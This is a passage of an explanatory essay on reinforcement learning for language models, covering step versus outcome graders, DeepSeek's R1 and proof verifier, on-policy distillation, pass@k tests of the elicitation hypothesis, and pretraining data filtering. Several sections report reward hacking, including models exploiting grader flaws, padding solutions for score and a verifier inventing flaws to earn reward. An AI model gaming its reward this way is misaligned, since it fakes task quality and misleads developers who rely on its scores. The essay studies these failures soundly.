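The two large graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small graders on identical ones, using the large step grader instead of people to judge the solutions. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data tested, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large grader worked better than labels based only on the final answer, because the grader could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Step labels still worked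 better than both, so knowing where the mistake was also helped.

The labelled data was also about 2.6 times as efficient when most of the solutions chosen for labelling were wrong ones that an earlier grader had rated highly. This selection applies shaped difficulty to the grader's training.

### Picking answers is not the same as training on them

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their result is about choosing among finished solutions, although people often cite it as evidence for training on feedback on each step.

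When a grader only chooses from a fixed set of solutions, a flaw in the grader matters only if one of them happens to exploit it. In RL, training changes the model in whatever direction raises its score, so the model becomes more likely to produce solutions that exploit the grader's flaws. A grader can be excellent at choosing among 1,860 solutions and still fail after a model has trained against it for millions of attempts.

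Combining step scores into a reward can itself create a flaw. Suppose the reward is the sum of the scores, and a good three-step solution gets 0.95 for each step, or 2.85 in total. Adding ten true but useless remarks at 0.99 each raises the total to 12.75. Multiplying the scores removes the incentive to add such remarks, but it also discourages useful checks, because every extra step lowers the product. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which studies small models, warns that step feedback can produce unnecessarily long reasoning unless developers also constrain the whole solution.

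### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, and labeling hard mathematics requires annotators who understand it. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to generate step labels automatically. The method cuts off a solution after a given step and has a model complete it eight times from there. In the simplest version, the step counts as good if at least one completion reaches the known answer. A finer version scores the step by the share of completions that do.

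These labels measure whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In attempt B, a model that continues from the wrong factorisation and makes no further mistakes will always get 24, so the method labels the step good. A strong model can also recover from mistakes. If it recovers 20% of the time, at least one of eight completions will succeed 83% of the time, and the simple label will usually miss the mistake.

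Unlike Lightman and colleagues, the team used its step grader for RL. The table gives accuracy with a single answer per problem.

| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 77.9% | 28.6% | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| RL with an outcome-trained grader | 81.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| RL with the step grader | 84.1% | 33.0% | 73.2% | 21.6% |

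Step scores beat outcome scores in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. For Mistral-7B, the outcome-trained grader produced about three-fifths of the gain achieved with step scores. Both graders were trained models, so the experiment doesn't show whether step scores would also beat a simple program that checks the final answer against the known one.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to produce the labels. Completing a six-step solution eight times from each of its first five steps takes about as much text as writing 20 full solutions. This extra work can be worthwhile because the developer does it only while collecting labels, and the trained grader can then score new steps with little computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still lists greater computing requirements and difficult training as drawbacks of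 step graders.

Other methods reward progress, which is how much each step changes the estimated chance of success. Suppose the chance in attempt C starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 with the right factors and to 0.9 with the right exponents, and falls to zero with the wrong multiplication. The step rewards are then +0.2, +0.2 and −0.9. They add up to −0.5, the adjustment that the outcome reward gave to every step, but now only the wrong multiplication is penalized.

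Rewarding progress also removes the benefit of padding, because a useless remark doesn't change the chance of success and so earns nothing. But it still rewards the wrong factorisation in B, and it depends on accurate estimates of that chance. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that methods of this kind are impractical for robots because they need many continuations from each point, and nobody can return a robot to the same situation at will.

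### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model could improve substantially at competition mathematics without feedback on each reasoning step. Its experimental model R1-Zero started from the base version of V3 and learned from two automatic rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, with 512 attempts per step (about 5.3 million in total), its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to check its work and return to earlier steps, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing so.

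*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning step graders:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels can't grow with the training run.
- A trained grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without doing better work. Retraining the grader takes more compute and complicates the process.

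Long reasoning makes the second problem harder. R1-Zero often tried an approach, found a flaw in it and went back. A grader that penalized every wrong step would discourage this exploration, even when it led to the right answer.

DeepSeek said that step graders are good at ranking finished answers, but judged that in large-scale RL the benefit was too small to justify the extra compute. The team added that its failure didn't prove the approach could never work. It didn't publish a controlled comparison between rewarding each step and rewarding the final answer, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit was.

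The objection about reward hacking also applies to outcome graders that are trained models. DeepSeek used trained graders to score complete answers for general qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. R1's success therefore supports using feedback that is hard to cheat, and only indirectly supports giving feedback on the final answer.

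Later papers report similar weaknesses. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step graders can exploit the graders' systematic errors, and proposes using a verifier to gate the step scores. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that step graders usually failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. The graders also did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step, which suggests that a grader may need to reason about a step before judging it.

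### Graders that read the whole solution

DeepSeek returned to trained graders ten months after R1, this time for mathematical proofs, where checking final answers doesn't work. A proof may have no number to check, and a model trained on final answers can still write invalid proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives a single score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

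The team used RL to train the verifier to match scores from mathematical experts. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it made up the flaws it listed. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

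The team then trained the model that writes the proofs to judge its own work as well. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. A worthless proof therefore gets a reward of 0.24 if the model accurately describes the faults, and nothing if it calls the proof complete. As the proofs improved and their errors became harder to find, the team had the verifier examine each one many times. In the last two rounds of training, this automatic process replaced human labels completely.

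The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of inference compute, starting each problem with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each proof, then revising the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore reflect both the new reward and a large search.

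This is feedback on reasoning, but it doesn't solve credit assignment during training, because the whole proof still gets one score. The list of faults is most useful afterwards, when the model can use it to repair a specific step.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar approach for tasks without a simple check. The model being trained is also the grader. It judges each complete attempt against a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain, and RL improves its judging along with its other skills. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this needs little human labelling and gives robust scores. But a model that grades its own work may miss the same errors in grading that it missed in answering.

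### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation provides much denser feedback. The model in training, called the student, writes an attempt. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives this formula for the feedback:

feedback = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

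The table applies it to attempt C with made-up probabilities, treating each number as one token.

| Token in attempt C | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4", the first exponent plus one | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| "20", the result of 4 × 3 × 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| "20", repeated as the final answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The penalty falls where the mistake happens, and the wrong final answer is not penalized because it follows from the line before. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, shows the same pattern in a student model's real attempt at a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model penalized the phrases that began the wrong approach, but not the final answer.

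The company also cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model by both methods from a similar starting point.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| With RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computing time, the most favourable result for dense feedback in any of these studies. But its 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. A company can ignore that extra time if it already has a strong model to use as the teacher, which isn't possible when it is trying to train the strongest model in the world.

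In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 60% to 70%. It estimated that this took nine to 30 times less compute than ordinary imitation training would have, but it projected that training run rather than carrying it out. Its claim about RL also relies on an estimate that Qwen's RL run used about as much compute as the projected run.

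The student may need far less feedback than this. In *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used the teacher only on problems that the student solved some of the time, and mainly on failed attempts whose internal states kept diverging from those of a successful one. The students did about as well on six mathematics benchmarks with 3.46% to 5.02% of the usual teacher input. Even dense feedback seems to help mostly on problems at the edge of the student's ability.

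A teacher also limits what the student can learn. Thinking Machines Lab calls the feedback "unhackable" because a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. This is a drawback when the teacher is worse than the student. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3 on AIME into a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7, and the student's score fell to about 50. The student improved only when SIA-Lab taught it the difference between the small model before and after RL, so that it learned what RL had changed without copying the small model's other behavior.

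### Long tasks

Agents, which carry out tasks over many actions, should benefit most from feedback on each step, since a single score at the end covers all of those actions. But their steps are harder to grade. A grader can check a line of algebra as soon as the model writes it, but may not know until an hour later whether opening a particular file was useful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the value of an agent's action must be estimated from eventual outcomes.

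Estimating the value of each step by repeatedly completing the task from that point takes too much compute on long tasks. Labelling every action in a 200-action task, with eight completions from each, takes about as much compute as running the whole task 800 times. The developer could use that compute to run about 800 more attempts and score each by its outcome.

One alternative is to have ordinary software check each step. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, each operation has set input and output types, and a program confirms that every step complies. A model can't pass such a check by sounding convincing, and nobody has to label the steps. But the check would miss some errors, such as a search that returned the wrong customer's records in the right format.

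Developers can also combine outcome rewards with feedback on each token. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains an agent on the results of its tasks. It adds a second term based on how much more or less likely each token becomes when the model also has privileged information from an adviser. The method caps this feedback so that a few tokens can't dominate training, and weights it relative to the task reward. The model's current parameters produce both sets of probabilities, so the outside adviser doesn't have to reveal its own.

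Token feedback can be unreliable on long tasks. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), summarizing a paper on the method's failures, calls the usual estimate surprisingly brittle on such tasks. DeepSeek also found the estimate noisy and often unstable. For V4, DeepSeek compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, rather than only the token the student wrote. This made training steadier but required special engineering to handle so many probabilities.

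### What has driven the gains

On the public evidence, most of the gains have come from outcome rewards with large amounts of compute. Process supervision in the strict sense, where a grader scores each step, has not driven gains at the frontier. It improved the choice among finished answers in 2023 and modestly improved small models in RL, but R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME without it.

There is a stronger case that on-policy distillation is important. For V4, DeepSeek replaced a mixed RL stage with distillation from more than ten specialist models. But those specialists had first learned their skills through RL, most of it with scores for complete attempts. The token-level feedback from distillation then merged those skills into one model.

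*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this division of labour as a general principle for when checkable training problems are scarce. It finds that outcome rewards work best for models strong enough to explore and discover better behaviour, and that dense feedback from a teacher works best for compressing that behaviour into another model. An earlier DeepSeek experiment fits the principle, although it used ordinary imitation of R1's written solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after its own large-scale RL, and 72.6% when trained to imitate R1 instead.

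Filling two gaps in the evidence could change this judgement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their rewards, and OpenAI already had the largest set of human step labels in 2023. Step feedback may therefore matter more inside those companies than it appears to from their publications. Also, none of these studies trains two copies of a large model with the same total compute, one on step feedback and the other on checked answers, while counting the cost of labels, graders and teachers.

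The case for process supervision is strongest where final answers are hard to check. When DeepSeek moved from problems with numerical answers to proofs, it needed a grader that could check the reasoning. Legal analysis and research planning create the same need. Progress in those fields may depend on whether developers can improve graders as fast as models learn to exploit them.

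## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME with little feedback beyond a check of its final answers. RL may have taught the model new ways to solve problems, or it may have made the model reliably solve problems that its base model could already solve occasionally. The second explanation, that RL mostly draws out abilities a model acquired in pretraining, is known as the elicitation hypothesis.

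If RL only elicits abilities the model already has, pretraining limits what the model can do, and better problems and feedback only help a developer reach that limit sooner. For shaped training to replace scale as the main driver of capability, RL has to add abilities, at least in the long run. Ord's view fits elicitation fairly well, because a model may know how to solve a problem but need a long answer to do it.

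### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning (RL) adds abilities or draws out existing ones by giving a model and its RL-trained version hundreds of attempts at each problem. They then compare the two on pass@k, the share of problems each one solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. RL raises the first pass rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%, because it strengthens a method that usually works and suppresses the unusual method the harder problem needs. For a problem with pass rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

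| Attempts | Base: easier | Base: harder | Base: average | Trained: easier | Trained: harder | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 100% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 23% | 61% |

The trained model does far better than the base model when each gets one attempt. The two perform about equally with eight attempts, and the base model does far better with 256. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants a single answer.

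### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL on mathematics. They used six mathematics benchmarks and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models almost always overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Results on programming and visual problems were similar, although most of the starting models there had some post-training before RL.

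The team also ran its own RL on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Much of the narrowing therefore came from continuing to train after most of the pass@1 gain had been made.

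One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After RL, the model solved 29 school mathematics problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each.

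Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern to the enormous number of texts a model could write. Attempts that stray far from what the base model would normally write almost always fail, so RL rarely has anything new to reward. Training a model to imitate a stronger one avoids this problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's written solutions beat its base model at every point on the curve. Since the same network could learn more, the limit in these experiments came from the training method.

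Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of RL on a trillion-parameter model, suggests that it might help for a while. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper's explanation for the early rise is still partly elicitation, because it describes the new reasoning patterns as dormant after pretraining.

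### Running out of room to answer

A model can also fail because it reaches its token limit before giving an answer. To separate this from other failures, Yang (2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*) compared 20 public RL models with the models they started from, which could already reason at length. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into finishing in time, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. The last part, which Yang calls reach, subtracts problems lost in the same way.

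With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the starting models scored 44% on these problems and the RL models scored 68%. The starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens, so longer answers could substitute for RL on these problems.

In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers at the limit used in training. Their average gain on physics came almost entirely from being right more often, which added 3.2 points, while finishing more often added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Eight attempts are also too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just five held up after more attempts and a closer reading.

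Letting a model reason before it answers can have the same effect as a longer limit. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that RL with reasoning switched off seemed to let the model solve many more problems, but no more than the original model could solve with reasoning switched on. When both models reasoned, RL still raised pass@1 by 7.2 points and made answers 25% shorter.

### Does longer training help?

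NVIDIA's ProRL study (2025) argued that RL can expand the range of problems a model solves if training continues for long enough and covers tasks on which the model starts out weak. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training of this kind, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model received about 16,000 GPU-hours of RL on roughly 136,000 problems from five fields. The training penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but the team periodically updated that copy so the model could keep changing. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put even its answers to simple arithmetic in the wrong kind of brackets.

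*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested ProRL's models with thousands of attempts per question. Four of its eight authors had worked on ProRL.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
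| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts, so RL can add the ability to solve some problems. But across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL gained 48 solved questions and lost 175. Luck affects both counts, since either model may miss a problem it solves very rarely, but luck alone is unlikely to make losses 3.6 times as common as gains.

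These results don't measure the limit set by pretraining, because ProRL's starting model had already been trained on R1's solutions, which may have taught it to do things its base model couldn't.

Averages can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) builds a benchmark from problems that the base model never solved in a realistic number of attempts. However, selecting problems this way exaggerates progress. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 54% chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training. A fair count has to subtract the problems that the model could solve before RL but not after, as Yang's does.

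### Training on problems that the model never solves

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model in three rounds to solve problems it couldn't learn from through RL because all its attempts failed. Each round began by testing the model with up to 256 attempts per problem. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the edge of what the first model could solve, and the first model learned to imitate them. Finally, the first model trained by RL on problems in a difficulty range chosen from the test results.

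Cai and colleagues classify a problem as "Beyond" if the model fails all 256 attempts. By their calculation, this suggests a pass rate below about 1.2%, but not necessarily zero. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Starting model | Before | After ordinary RL | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 49% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65% | 66% | 73% |
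| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 57% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49% | 34% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35% | 37% | 41% |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Results on the training problems also improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 113 "Beyond" problems, of which 77 became solvable, while only nine others became "Beyond", an imbalance too large to be chance. But nearly all of that progress came in the first round, and the "Beyond" count then stayed between 41 and 45. Only Qwen3-8B improved steadily, with its count falling from 88 to 71, 58 and then 48.

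These gains may not come from RL alone, because the model also imitated between 60 and 103 solutions from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation can raise the whole curve. Comparing this model with one trained on the same solutions without RL would help separate the two effects.

The low starting scores also call for caution. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length could produce such a score, and some of the improvement would then have come from finishing within the limit. Cai and colleagues also count 226 of 538 previously unsolved test problems as solved, but their counts for three of the five models don't match their percentages, so the averages are safer to use.

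Other experiments do not use a teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of artificial problems designed to require new strategies, and RL in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on one family. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extended pass@k to models that use tools. In one category of tasks, the trained agent scored 0.33 with one attempt and the untrained agent scored 0.36, but the trained agent scored higher with 64 attempts. This reverses the pattern in mathematics. The result came from few problems, but it suggests that findings from single written answers may not apply to agents, which can learn something from each action.

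### Rewards that contain no information

Some of the most surprising evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities comes from rewarding a model at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment in which rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model.

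It isn't clear why random rewards improved the Qwen model's results. One possible cause is clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping may favour habits the model already has, such as writing out code to work through a problem. The model may also have memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards push the model towards retrieving stored answers. Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

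*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and they raised the model above its best-of-16 score from before training. Random rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. The finding therefore offers little support for a general theory of RL, though it does give developers reason to distrust gains on old benchmarks. A developer could train a second copy with random rewards and count only the improvement beyond that copy's, which here would be about eight points.

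### Starting reinforcement learning during pretraining

If RL only draws out abilities learned in pretraining, it should achieve little on a model that has barely begun pretraining. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested this with a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical text. The team saved copies of the model during pretraining, then trained each copy by RL alone, by imitating written solutions, or by imitation followed by RL.

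RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of this size, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in the best of four runs, though some early runs gained nothing. From about 10 billion tokens, the results became reliable, and RL alone matched imitation followed by RL. On the harder MATH problems, RL added 5 to 10 points but never caught up with the methods that used written solutions.

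RL's apparent effect also depended on the order of training. Pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when RL came directly after pretraining, but when it came after imitation, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly. The team suspects that imitation had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving it little to discover during RL. If so, experiments that start from heavily trained models will tend to underestimate what RL can add. But 32 attempts may be too few to tell, since many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only at higher numbers of attempts.

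These results fit the joint scaling law from chess, in which RL helps weak base models but helps better ones more.

### Is pass@k a fair test?

With enough attempts, a model can get a short answer right by luck. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Blind guessing would find the answer 23% of the time within 256 attempts, 64% within 1,024, and almost always within 8,192. Models don't guess every number equally often, but the AIME scores in Wu and colleagues' largest test still deserve little weight. Lucky guesses are even more likely on multiple-choice tests, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves them out of its pass@k comparisons. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using between 2 and 32 attempts, which limits lucky guesses but also misses rare abilities.

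Luck probably doesn't explain why the curves cross. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to GSM8K questions it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions. On similarly hard AIME problems, they found one for five of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and another model judges the reasoning to be correct too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses it to defend RL. But *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning and found that the judges rarely noticed. It also found that a higher token limit could raise pass@64 by more than 50 points, so both models in a comparison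 need the same generous limit.

### From one in a million to routine

A deeper problem, which even a perfect grader wouldn't solve, is deciding how many attempts to allow the model. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every token some probability, so any answer is technically possible for any base model. With unlimited attempts, the elicitation hypothesis is true by definition, so it can be tested only for a stated number of attempts.

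RL can give a model what is in practice a new ability by making it more reliable at steps it could already perform. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 98% per choice, it succeeds 67% of the time. At 10 cents per attempt, the average cost of a success falls from about $100,000 to 15 cents. The user of the base model would also need a way to recognize the one success among a million failures.

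RL would struggle to make this improvement by training only on the full task, because successes would be too rare. Even R1-Zero's training run spread its 5.3 million attempts over many problems. A developer would have to start with shorter tasks, show the model some solutions or reward partial progress. Shaped difficulty could therefore matter most for abilities that a base model has but shows too rarely for RL to find. In that case, pretraining determines RL's starting point without necessarily determining how far RL can improve the model.

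AI models solved several open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can do more than reproduce results people already knew. Their proofs don't show which stage of training produced this ability. A base model might have learned the necessary techniques from existing mathematics and needed RL only to combine them reliably, or RL might have taught it some of those techniques. To find out, the developers would have to give the base models the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

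## Whether better-chosen pretraining text can replace more of it

Developers can shape a base model's abilities before RL begins by choosing which pages to train it on, when in training to use them, and which ones to have other models rewrite. If these choices matter a lot, some of the progress that people credit to larger pretraining runs came from better text.

### Better text or better design?

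In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that tried to separate the effects of training recipes and training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe, covering the network's design and training settings, and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and uses far more sophisticated filtering. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

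Patel and Han reported their results as compute-efficiency gains. For example, if a model trained on the 2019 text scores 40% after 10¹⁹ operations, and a model of the same design trained on the 2025 text reaches 40% after 8.3 × 10¹⁷, the gain is the first amount divided by the second, or 12. Training on the newer text would then take a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. They found a gain of 12.0 from better text and 3.7 from better design.

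The gains from better recipes and better text were largely additive. Patel and Han trained every combination of recipe and text at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so better text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap. If they were independent, making both changes would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. If they measured each separate gain from the 2019 starting point, the share of the joint gain credited to each change depends on which change comes first.

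| Change made first | Gain from text | Gain from design | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12 | 1.25 | 15 |
| Design | 4 | 3.7 | 15 |

Text comes out ahead in both rows, but only narrowly in the second.

### What a small experiment can miss

These models were tiny. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Chinchilla itself used nearly 60,000 times as much compute.

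Patel and Han think this scale undervalues model design, because many design changes, such as mixture-of-experts models and ways of keeping training stable, mainly make large runs possible and are hardly needed in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most progress in training software may come from better data, and much of the rest from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales.

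The choice of benchmarks matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The collections might have ranked differently on a programming test.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how much the result depends on the choice of test. Its method ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the top pages. Across more than 500 models, it needed 4.7 times less compute than training on the unfiltered collection to reach the same average score. The gain was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. When the method targeted ten common benchmarks,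 its model beat one trained with an ordinary quality filter on those ten. It scored about two points lower on 39 others, so some of the gain came from matching the text to the test.

Filtering pretraining text can improve a model's benchmark scores while making its loss worse. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that learn to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages most like the trusted set. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the trusted documents. They show that this happens because the filter favours pages unlike ordinary web text, so the pages it keeps represent only part of the trusted set. A developer who looked only at loss on that set could reject a filter that improved the model's answers.

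### Filtering leaves less to read

Filtering also shrinks a collection, which becomes a problem for a large model. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion tokens of text by 2023. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered version, has 3.8 trillion. The table shows how many passes through each version it would take to train a model on 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

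| Version of Common Crawl | Tokens | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 240 trillion | 0.14 |
| RefinedWeb rules (lighter filtering) | 24 trillion | 1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline (strict filtering) | 3.8 trillion | 8.7 |

A model learns less from a page with each rereading, and may start to memorize it instead of learning anything general. Earlier research found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) found, in theory and in experiments with language models, that how many passes are useful depends on the size and makeup of the collection.

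Large models also need less filtering. A small model has few parameters, so learning patterns from junk text takes up capacity it needs for useful text. A large model has enough capacity to learn both and keep them apart.

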